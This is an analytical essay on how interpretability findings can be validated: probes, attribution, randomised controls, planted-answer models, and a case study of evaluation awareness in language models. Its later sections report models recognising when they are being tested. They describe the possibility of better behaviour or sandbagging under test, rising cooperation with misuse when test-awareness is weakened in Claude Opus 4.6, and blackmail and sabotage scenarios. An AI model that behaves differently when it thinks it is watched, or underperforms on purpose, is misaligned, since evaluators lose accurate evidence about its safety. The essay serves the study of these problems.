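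A layer that does no better than a random one may still contain the information, because even random layers preserve much of the input. The test therefore measures what training added to the parts of the model that researchers randomise. If they keep the embeddings, as in the third experiment, it tests only the layers after them.

In the exclamation-mark example, this test would catch only part of the problem. A probe for anger would probably be about as accurate on a randomised urgency model as on the trained one, because a random network still distinguishes messages with exclamation marks from messages without them. The company would learn that the probe's accuracy was no evidence of anything the model had learned. But all three estimates of 0.6 would pass, because rewriting messages, removing the probe's direction and adding up attribution scores would give haphazard results on random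 networks and a consistent 0.6 on the trained one, which has learned to respond to something in those messages. Random labels, as in the control tasks for probes, would not help either, because they have no connection with exclamation marks. *The Dead Salmons* calls passing such a test a low bar.

### Separating the property from the confound

If staff suspect exclamation marks, they can write messages with all four combinations of anger and punctuation. In the example, the urgency scores would be:

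| | No exclamation mark | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Angry | 0.2 | 0.8 |

An exclamation mark adds 0.6 to the score whether or not the message is angry, and anger has no effect when punctuation is held constant. The new messages also correct the results of the other two methods. A probe fitted on all four kinds of message can no longer use punctuation to detect anger, and removing the probe's direction leaves the score unchanged. Angry phrases without exclamation marks get an attribution score of zero.

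Researchers can apply the same design to their own experimental set-up by changing the set-up and the model one at a time. Vera Zúñiga (2026) did this in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, after misreading a result for four months. The "probes" in the title are experiments that feed a model its own output, not classifiers. A program arranges tokens in a ring and repeatedly has a language model replace each one based on a few neighbours on either side. It runs two copies of the ring that differ at first by one token and use the same random numbers, so every later difference comes from that token.

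Vera Zúñiga lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and the ring abruptly froze between 0.4343 and 0.4391. The frozen ring was mostly line breaks, which filled 81 of its 96 positions at the lowest temperature, though the sharp change had looked like a precise discovery about language models. Showing the model one extra token that marks the start of a text cut the share of the most common token from 74% to 24%. The model behaved like the controls when it saw four neighbours on each side instead of two.

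Other measurements did depend on the model. Vera Zúñiga kept the set-up fixed and tested one model at successive stages of its training. The rate at which the two copies grew apart rose from −0.02 after 256 training steps to 0.07 after 512 and 0.19 after 1,000, and this increase must come from the model. However, the same rate was nearly useless for comparing different models, because their ranking changed from one run to the next.

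Vera Zúñiga concludes that the freezing comes from the set-up and not from any language model. That is slightly too strong, because GPT-2 Medium did not freeze in the same set-up, and its most common token filled only 15% of the ring. The freezing needs both this set-up and a model that tends to fall back on line breaks. Such interactions are a reason to test all four combinations. If the urgency model responded only to anger and an exclamation mark together, adding only one of them to a calm message without an exclamation mark would have no effect, and the company would wrongly rule out both.

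The study also found a source of shared bias in its own analysis scripts. When ranking numbers, fifteen of them broke ties by position in the list. One measurement was zero in all 24 cases, yet a script reported a correlation of 0.83 between it and the rate at which the copies grew apart, because the script had in effect correlated that rate with the order of the list. Correcting the error changed five results but no conclusions. If the company used one faulty script to analyse all three of its methods, they could agree because of its error. Testing the script on a constant would reveal the fault, since a constant can't correlate with anything.

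Noël's directions for detecting whether a model recognises a test would have done badly here, because their scores depended far more on the prompts than on the model. The prompts were an obvious thing to vary in that study, but the company has no similar reason to suspect punctuation, and it can't write messages to cover every possible confound.

### Looking for the same result in new settings

Testing in a new setting may expose a confound that nobody has thought of. If the company repeats its tests on messages from another department, where customers write differently, the link between anger and exclamation marks may be weaker. The methods would then stop agreeing, or their estimates would change, and staff could look for the reason.

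Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes a formal version for claims about circuits, which are sets of internal components that together perform some part of a computation. The settings are languages, scripts and writing styles. In Long's main example, a model translates English, German and Spanish sentences into French, and the claim is that a certain circuit controls whether the translation uses gender-inclusive words such as "iel". Researchers test the claim with many interventions of four kinds:

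1. Remove the circuit. The model's preference for inclusive words should fall by at least a set amount.
2. Replace the circuit's activations with those from a sentence that requires a different gender. The preference should shift in the predicted direction.
3. Replace them with activations from a sentence that has the same meaning in another language. The preference should hardly change.
4. Change only the components that track the language or style. Again, the preference should hardly change.

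The circuit's score is the share of interventions that turn out as predicted. Researchers accept the claim only if the score reaches a threshold in each language, which is stricter than requiring a high average. A circuit that scored 95% in English and German but 40% in Spanish would average 77%, even though the explanation fails in Spanish.

A circuit that does nothing passes every test of the third kind. It also can't fail tests of the fourth kind, which change other components, so it could score 50% if the four kinds were equally common. Long therefore suggests running the procedure on placebos, such as random circuits, and setting the threshold so that few of them pass.

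Long's paper is a protocol for a future comparison. It specifies the models, datasets and competing methods but reports no results, so there is no evidence yet that the rule rejects false claims more reliably than simpler tests.

There is still a good argument for using several kinds of intervention. *The Dead Salmons* gives the example of a model with two internal components, A and B, that both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1. Researchers often test a circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking that the output stays the same. A alone, B alone and both together all pass this test, which leaves three incompatible explanations. Preferring the simplest doesn't help, because A and B are equally simple. Setting only A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out "only B matters", and setting only B to 1 rules out "only A matters"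 in the same way. Long's first kind of intervention also rules out both single-component explanations, because removing just one component has no effect.

Finding the same component in several settings is weaker evidence than showing that it has the same effect in all of them. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for internal features related to translation in two versions of Google's Gemma model, under four combinations of source, target and prompt language. In Gemma 2, between 42 and 83 features met its criteria in each combination, but only 22 met them in all four. It treated the features that recurred in all four as candidates, then tested whether such a feature still affected the output when the languages changed.

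Requiring a result to hold everywhere can also lead researchers to reject true claims. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) studied how models from five families make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages, and found that the languages share only part of the circuitry. Requiring an identical circuit in every language would therefore rule out a real mechanism. Long avoids this by allowing a different circuit in each language and using a learned function to convert activations from one language to another. But a powerful enough function can make almost any circuit fit. *The Dead Salmons* cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods from the same theoretical tradition can find explanations in random networks. Anyone who tries Long's rule should therefore run the whole procedure on a randomised model as well as on placebo circuits.

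The choice of settings matters more than their number. The company might translate its messages into German and Spanish and find the same 0.6 each time, because a translator keeps the exclamation marks. Formal letters of complaint would be a better choice, since an angry customer may write one without exclamation marks. Long also warns against using a language model to check that the versions mean the same thing, because its errors may correlate with those of the model under study.

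### Planting the answer

The company could also choose a property, train a model to use it, and check whether the methods find it. Researchers have built such planted-answer models for many purposes, including the study of evaluation awareness. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 of them to test whether interpretability methods help people predict what a model will do.

Each model answers yes or no to a question, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten fields such as the car's colour and horsepower. Zhong and colleagues generated a random decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields, and fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small language model, on 100,000 examples that followed it. They kept only models that were more than 95% accurate on new examples. The tree never appears in the prompt, so a method can't extract it from there.

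A model may also describe its own rule when asked, so unless researchers control for this, an interpretability method can get credit for information that a simple question would have revealed. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained the models in three ways. Some learned to give only the answer, some to add a faithful explanation that named the correct fields, and the rest to add a false explanation that named entirely different fields. They trained 20 models for each combination of three explanation conditions, four tree sizes and three topics, for a total of 720.

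To score a method, they gave a language model ten of the planted-answer model's decisions, together with the method's output on the same ten inputs. It wrote down its best guess at the rule, and a second language model applied that guess to 90 further inputs. The figures below are the percentages of these predictions that matched the planted-answer model's own decisions:

| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful explanation | False explanation |
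|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Internal features chosen by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

RelP (relevance patching) is a more elaborate gradient-based attribution method. The logit lens shows which tokens the model would favour if it stopped at a middle layer. The internal features come from a second network, as in earlier examples. Circuit tracing follows their influence through the layers.

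When the models explained themselves faithfully, asking them worked best. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient-based methods improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points. No other method gave a reliable gain, and circuit tracing did slightly worse than using no method in two of the three conditions.

These gains are small, and each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about ±2 points. The advantage is much clearer when the task is only to name the fields in the rule. On a measure that combines missed fields and false alarms, RelP scored 78.4 without explanations, compared with 61.6 for the ten decisions alone. RelP often identified the right fields but not the thresholds, so the predictions were still wrong. For trees with four fields, every method's accuracy was close to 60%.

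A simple program with no access to the model's internals did about as well as the gradient, scoring 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten decisions and combined their votes, but it did have built-in information that the rule was a decision tree.

To explain why most of the methods failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores that each gave to five of the fields in the 80 car models without explanations. They worked out how much of the variance in the scores depended on which field it was, how much more on the field's value, and how much more on whether the field was in the planted rule:

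| Method | Which field (%) | Its value (%) | Whether it is in the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4 | 1.9 | 55.5 |
| Gradient | 5.3 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| Logit lens | 46.8 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Internal features, weighted by their descriptions | 32.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Internal features chosen by gradient | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The logit lens gave some fields high scores whether or not the model used them. For example, it detected that the prompt mentioned the car's colour, not that colour affected the decision. The weighted internal features had a similar problem. If both methods happened to favour the same fields, they would agree with each other whatever rule each model followed, and only the planted answer would show that both were wrong. This explanation doesn't fit the last row, where the scores depended on almost nothing that Zhong and colleagues measured.

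Pando's main comparison has no trained probe, so it can't show how often a probe, an attribution method and a behavioural test would all be wrong at once. The company could measure this by fine-tuning copies of the urgency model to respond to exclamation marks and ignore anger, then counting how often all three methods wrongly indicate that the model uses anger. Triple collocation and latent class analysis require assumptions about such joint errors, which the company would observe directly in this test.

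The test would need many copies. If the three methods never made a joint error in 20 copies, the true rate of joint errors could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. In the earlier calculation, even a 10% chance of a confound limited how confident the company could be. Ruling out a rate of 10% takes 29 copies without a joint error, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

### Whether a planted answer is a standard

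For some claims, a planted answer gives the company what Crane had with his motion platform, a setting that determines the truth. If a rule depends on three fields and a model follows it on more than 95% of new examples, a method that indicates the model ignores those fields is wrong.

Claims about what a model represents are different, because researchers choose the rule they plant in the training data, but training determines how the model stores it. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that their models contain anything like a decision tree. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a network can even store something nobody planted. They created artificial languages in which a word and its grammatical class, such as noun or verb, each affected which token came next. Some also had extra effects for particular combinations of word and class, as if "walk" had a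 special meaning as a verb that neither "walk" nor "verb" could explain. They trained small networks on these languages and measured how much of the activations was specific to such combinations.

In languages without combination effects, nonlinear networks still had measurable combination effects in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The effects were small, about 0.6% of the representation in the widest networks. A researcher who used the language as the ground truth would have counted all these findings as false alarms, even though the networks did contain the effects.

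Houghton and colleagues could tell the difference because they had also checked their measurement on activations whose components they set directly, and it recovered those components almost exactly. In this check the correct answers are known for the activations, but the activations don't come from a trained network, so a method could pass and still struggle with a real one. Planting in the data uses a real network, but the correct answers are known only for its behaviour.

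Fine-tuning may also store a property differently from the original training. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned their models by adding a small, restricted set of adjustments to a finished network, and a rule learned this way may be unusually easy or hard for some methods to detect. The internal features in their comparison came from Gemma before the fine-tuning, so there may have been no feature for the planted rule to activate. The features' poor results are therefore weaker evidence about properties that Gemma learned in its original training.

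Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on Pando are informative even though it is artificial, because methods that fail with ten labelled fields and a short rule are unlikely to work in a real audit. That is persuasive for methods whose failure has nothing to do with fine-tuning, but success on such a test doesn't show that a method will work in a real audit. If the company's methods correctly did not flag anger in any copy trained on exclamation marks, it would have good evidence that they can distinguish anger from exclamation marks in those copies. To extend that conclusion to the model it uses, the company would have to assume that the original training stored the two in a similar way.

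## A worked case on whether a language model recognises that it is being tested

The urgency model is invented, but researchers have applied the same kinds of method to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in real models. Developers judge a model's safety partly by how it behaves in staged situations, and the results could be misleading if the model recognises the test. It might behave better than it would with real users, or do badly on purpose when the test concerns dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

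The problem already affects safety work. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess an advanced model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

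### Three measures

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three main ways:

1. They ask the model after an interaction whether it was a test or real use.
2. They count how often the model mentions a test, in its reasoning or its answer, when nobody has asked.
3. They examine its activations, usually with a probe.

Asking the model whether it is being tested shows whether it can tell a test from real use once someone raises the subject. But *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) points out that the question itself suggests a test. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model had noticed earlier, and the model could also answer falsely. Counting how often the model mentions being tested doesn't require asking it, but misses any recognition that it doesn't put into words. A probe doesn't depend on what the model says, but it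 shows only that some difference between tests and real use can be decoded from the model's activations.

How often a model mentions being tested can depend on which versions of a conversation are counted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, of whether models would sabotage safety research at a simulated AI company. A second language model played the user and made up the results of the tested model's actions. It could also return to an earlier point and try again, and often did so when the tested model suspected a test. The final version of a conversation is therefore less likely to contain a mention than the discarded ones. The paper reports the rate for the final version, for any version and averaged over all versions.

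A model might recognise a test because the simulated user and files look fake, or because the task is one it would rarely meet in real use. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues took real coding sessions from their own institute and ran the same tasks in the simulator. They then showed models a real and a simulated transcript and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Models could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, so they seem to have recognised those tests more from the tasks than from the simulator. Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of recognition is less of a problem if the same tasks also occur in real use, because the tasks would arouse the same suspicion there.

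### When the measures move apart

UK AISI later compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite the results from the system card for Opus 4.6, the long safety report that Anthropic published with the model:

| | Detected the test when asked (%) | Mentioned a test unprompted (%) |
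|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5 | 2.3 |

Someone who counted only mentions would conclude that evaluation awareness fell by about four-fifths from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. If each model recognised tests exactly as often as it said so when asked, and mentioned a test only when it recognised one, then Opus 4.5 mentioned 88% (11.0/12.5) of the tests it recognised, and Opus 4.6 only 5% (2.3/45.5). The first assumption is doubtful, because the question may have prompted the recognition. The detection rate could also be higher because the model is readier to call anything a test, which researchers can check by asking the same question about real sessions. Still, mentions fell while detection when asked rose, so the two measures can't both be tracking the same thing.

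The system card makes a similar point about Anthropic's own count of mentions. It calls the improved score confounded because the model can often distinguish tests from real use without saying so, in a passage quoted by the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*. Souly and colleagues had found a smaller divergence between two earlier models. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases and the Opus 4.5 preview did so in 17.1%, yet the preview was better at identifying tests when asked, by 2 to 3 percentage points in some settings.

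Anthropic also tried to measure unspoken recognition in Opus 4.6, using an Activation Oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the test scenario, Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail someone. Anthropic applied the oracle to 50 random tokens from each answer and counted the model as aware if the oracle's output for any of them suggested that the model was thinking about a test. The resulting rate was very high, but checking 50 tokens per answer also makes a false positive more likely. If the oracle wrongly indicated a test for 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, Anthropic would count the model as aware in about 64% of answers (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) even if the model never recognised the test.

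Heidari and colleagues compared a probe's scores with models' mentions of being tested, prompt by prompt, in six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. At each model's best layer, the probe separated prompts in an honesty benchmark from real chats with an AUC above 0.7. Within the benchmark, however, its score was almost unrelated to how clearly the model mentioned a test. The strongest rank correlation in any model was 0.188, and random directions reached 0.134 in the same model.

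This gap is less surprising than it looks, because the models hardly ever mentioned a test. If a share p of answers contain a mention and the rest are tied at zero, the rank correlation can't exceed about

√(3p(1 − p)).

Mentions were so rare that even a perfect probe would have had a low correlation with them. In the model with the most mentions, 6.1% of answers contained at least a weak or ambiguous one, which limited the correlation to 0.41. In the model with the fewest, the share was 0.17% and the limit was 0.07.

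### What the probes detected

The first probe results, from Nguyen and colleagues' study of the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, looked encouraging. They wrote questions such as whether the model knew it was being evaluated, added the answer "yes" or "no", and used the average difference in activations between the two answers as the probe's direction. On a separate dataset of test and real-use prompts, this direction had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The probe also classified 81% to 100% of the prompts in three datasets for studying deception as tests, and 37% in a fourth.

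Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe detected meaningful features of evaluation. But tests differ from chats in more ways than length and special characters, so a classifier given all the words would have been a stronger control. They also chose the best of 80 layers using the same dataset on which they report the AUC, so the figure is somewhat inflated. Some real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems got test-like scores, which was already a hint of another explanation.

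Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested that explanation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned to separate ordinary benchmark questions from real users' messages of similar length. Devbunova then had a language model rewrite users' messages in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice, and added free-form prompts taken from the first lines of dialogues in another benchmark. A second probe, with what Devbunova calls paired training, learned from all four kinds of prompt. The last two columns give the share that each probe classified as tests:

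| Origin | Format | Standard probe (%) | Paired probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Real users | Free-form | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Real users, rewritten | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Dialogue benchmark | Free-form | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The standard probe's output tracked the format of the messages almost perfectly. Rewriting messages in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on its output, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

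The paired probe's success is harder to interpret. Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four sources, so it may simply have learned to identify the sources. The last row supports this, because the first line of a dialogue is unlikely to reveal that it comes from a benchmark, yet the probe classified every such line as a test. It also classified none of the prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests. Testing it on sources absent from its training would show whether it had learned anything more general.

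Another problem is that Devbunova labels a rewritten message as real use because a real user wrote the original. The model sees only a multiple-choice question, which it might reasonably take for a test. If it does, the standard probe correctly identifies what the model took the prompt for, even though it misidentifies where the prompt came from. Format would then be a cue that the model uses rather than a confound. To tell which it is, researchers need to know which prompts the model took for tests.

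### A model trained to signal recognition

Donnelly and colleagues tried to provide this information with a planted-answer model. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained the fine-tuned model to keep adding the sign but stop discussing tests in its reasoning.

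They then built three kinds of detector on the original Qwen model, which had never learned what the sign meant. They used these detectors to predict from the fine-tuned model's activations whether the sign would appear. The first kind was a set of ten linear probes. They computed four from the difference in average activations between prompts that announced a test and prompts that announced real use, and trained the other six on passages in which the original model had mentioned a test.

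The second was the Jacobian Lens, which estimates which words a middle layer's activations h make the model more likely to output. It replaces all the later layers with a single matrix J, the average rate at which their output changes with h. The estimated token scores are U·J·h, where U is the matrix that normally turns the final activations into a score for each token. Donnelly and colleagues added up the resulting probabilities for words about testing and for words about real use, and combined the two totals in 22 ways. The third kind of detector was an Activation Oracle, which they asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

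Every detector worked best just before the model began its reasoning. These are the AUCs there for the best version of each:

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (tasks with hints of a test) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
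| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

None of these detectors is reliable enough to tell whether the model will signal that it is being tested in a particular conversation. The medians also overstate the detectors' performance, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best version of each method using the same labels used to score it. BBH should count for little, because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians are 0.53, 0.66 and 0.56.

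One of the weaker probes, with a median of 0.485, used the same 16 pairs of prompts as the probe that Heidari and colleagues tested. Heidari and colleagues got AUCs above 0.7 by comparing one dataset with another, whereas Donnelly and colleagues compared prompts within each dataset, where the format varies less. The studies used different models, but we would expect this gap in results if much of the earlier success came from differences between datasets.

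Adding this direction to the activations nevertheless raised the sign's frequency on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5.0% to 40.8%. Heidari and colleagues also found that adding their version of the direction made models mention tests more, although the direction hardly predicted which prompts would lead to a mention. A successful intervention is therefore weak evidence that the underlying probe detects the model's ordinary recognition of tests.

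### Whether the sign follows the question format

The detectors may not deserve all the blame, because the sign itself seems to depend heavily on format. Donnelly and colleagues ran the model with different statements in its instructions. The figures show how often it added the sign:

| Prompts | No statement (%) | "Deployed" (%) | "Not being evaluated" (%) | "Undergoing evaluation" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
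| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 99.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 99.8 |
| IFEval (free-form instructions) | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 51.4 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 94.3 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 62.1 |

Without a statement, the sign appeared less often on two benchmarks, IFEval and HarmBench, than in real conversations. The pattern was similar on a safety benchmark that presents harmful material in several formats, where the sign appeared on 1.5% of direct requests and 18.9% of multiple-choice questions. The training may have encouraged this, because for its second stage Donnelly and colleagues kept answers with the sign for benchmark questions and answers without it for WildChat messages. This contrast is close to the one that misled Devbunova's standard probe.

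A single sentence denying an evaluation almost eliminated the sign everywhere, so format can't be the whole explanation. Donnelly and colleagues take this as evidence that the sign tracks the concept of evaluation. However, the model would produce much the same table if it followed a simpler rule of adding the sign when the instructions announce an evaluation, or when the question looks like an exam question and the instructions don't deny an evaluation. Telling the model that a business customer was using it barely changed the results on MMLU. Donnelly and colleagues reply that a model in real use can still undergo an evaluation, which is true but doesn't rule out the simpler rule.

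The original model's reasoning helps show what the sign tracks. When the original model had remarked that a question looked like a test question, the fine-tuned model added the sign 72% of the time, compared with 17% in other cases. When the original model had suspected that the user intended to test it, the sign appeared only 11% of the time, compared with 24% in other cases. The sign is therefore a reasonable label for recognising exam-like questions but a poor one for suspecting a staged situation, and that suspicion matters more for safety tests. A probe that detected it perfectly could score badly if the sign were used as the label.

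It would be useful to run Devbunova's prompts through this model next. If the rewritten user messages got the sign about as often as MMLU questions, the standard probe's 94.5% would not be an error about this model.

### Which cues drive recognition

Attribution could help separate the cues a model uses from those that only a probe responds to. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, combined attribution with probes and behavioural tests on small open models. They asked Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium to classify prompts with one word, "Evaluation" or "Deployment". They then used integrated gradients, with zeros as the replacement value, to explain the difference between the two words' scores.

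In the smaller model, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the attribution, concentrated on features such as multiple-choice markers. In the larger model, they accounted for about 45%. The reasons models gave for their classifications fit this pattern. In three models with fewer than five billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking content made up at least 90% of the stated reasons. In the two largest, they made up 60% to 66%, and about a third of the reasons involved reasoning about the purpose of the prompt or memory of known benchmarks.

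This agreement is weaker than it seems, because Singh and Chaudhary had a language model write the 300 prompts for the attribution study around two kinds of cue, formatting and artificial content, which gave other cues little chance to stand out. To check whether removing the cues changed the classification, they had a language model rewrite 200 prompts using phrases that the attribution had linked to real use. The answer switched to "Deployment" in 48% of cases on average, and subtracting a probe's direction as well raised this to 71%. But they also told the rewriting model to remove all testing language and make every prompt sound like real use. They had no comparison in which it rewrote the prompts without the attribution results, so we can't tell whether those results helped.

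More importantly, the attribution explains the answer to a direct question about testing. The missing experiment would explain recognition that nobody had asked about:

1. Choose an unprompted signal, such as a mention in the model's reasoning or the section sign.
2. Write prompts with cues that can be added or removed separately, such as a multiple-choice layout or an obviously invented name.
3. Remove each cue from a prompt that contains them all, and add each to a prompt that contains none. Generate many answers each time and record how often the signal appears.
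4. Compute attributions for the same cues, with the version that lacks the cue as the replacement value, and see whether they predict these changes.
5. Record how each cue changes a probe's score.

The third step has to both remove and add cues, because if either of two cues is enough for recognition, removing only one may have no effect. EvalAwareBench contains removable cues, and Donnelly and colleagues ran versions with all seven of their cues, with each cue removed in turn, and with no cues. Adding cues one at a time would complete the design. Generating the answers afresh also avoids the self-attribution fallacy, which is crediting the result to words the model wrote itself.

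If a multiple-choice layout changed the probe's score but not the signal, the layout would probably be a confound in the probe, but if it changed both, it would be a cue that the model uses.

### What the combined evidence licenses

Many models can tell some tests from real use when asked. Devbunova cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models classified transcripts with an AUC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people. The near-chance results from UK AISI's matched coding tasks show that this ability depends on the test. A single figure for a model's evaluation awareness therefore means little without a description of the tests used.

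For Opus 4.6, the evidence shows that fewer mentions of being tested don't prove less recognition, but it doesn't establish how often the model recognises a test unprompted. In UK AISI's tests, that rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2%, if the question itself prompted nearly all the other detections, to 45% or more. The probe studies can't narrow this range because they used other models and their results depend too much on prompt format. The Activation Oracle can't narrow it much either until someone measures how often it indicates a test when the model has recognised none.

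Even without knowing that rate, developers can test whether behaviour changes when recognition becomes less likely. Anthropic tried this by weakening four directions in Opus 4.6's activations, derived from contrasting prompts such as one about "undergoing testing" and one about "having a conversation". Weakening the direction from that pair moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions. Weakening the other three directions or random controls had much smaller effects, which fits Noël's finding that such directions depend on how the prompts are worded.

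Anthropic concludes that its tests may understate how readily the model would cooperate with misuse outside testing. It also offers another possible explanation, that the model detects misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would show the same caution with real users. On the blackmail scenario and two similar tests, misbehaviour stayed near zero throughout. This is only partly reassuring, because the model may often still have recognised the blackmail scenario as a test. The Activation Oracle indicated fairly high rates of recognition there even after the intervention.
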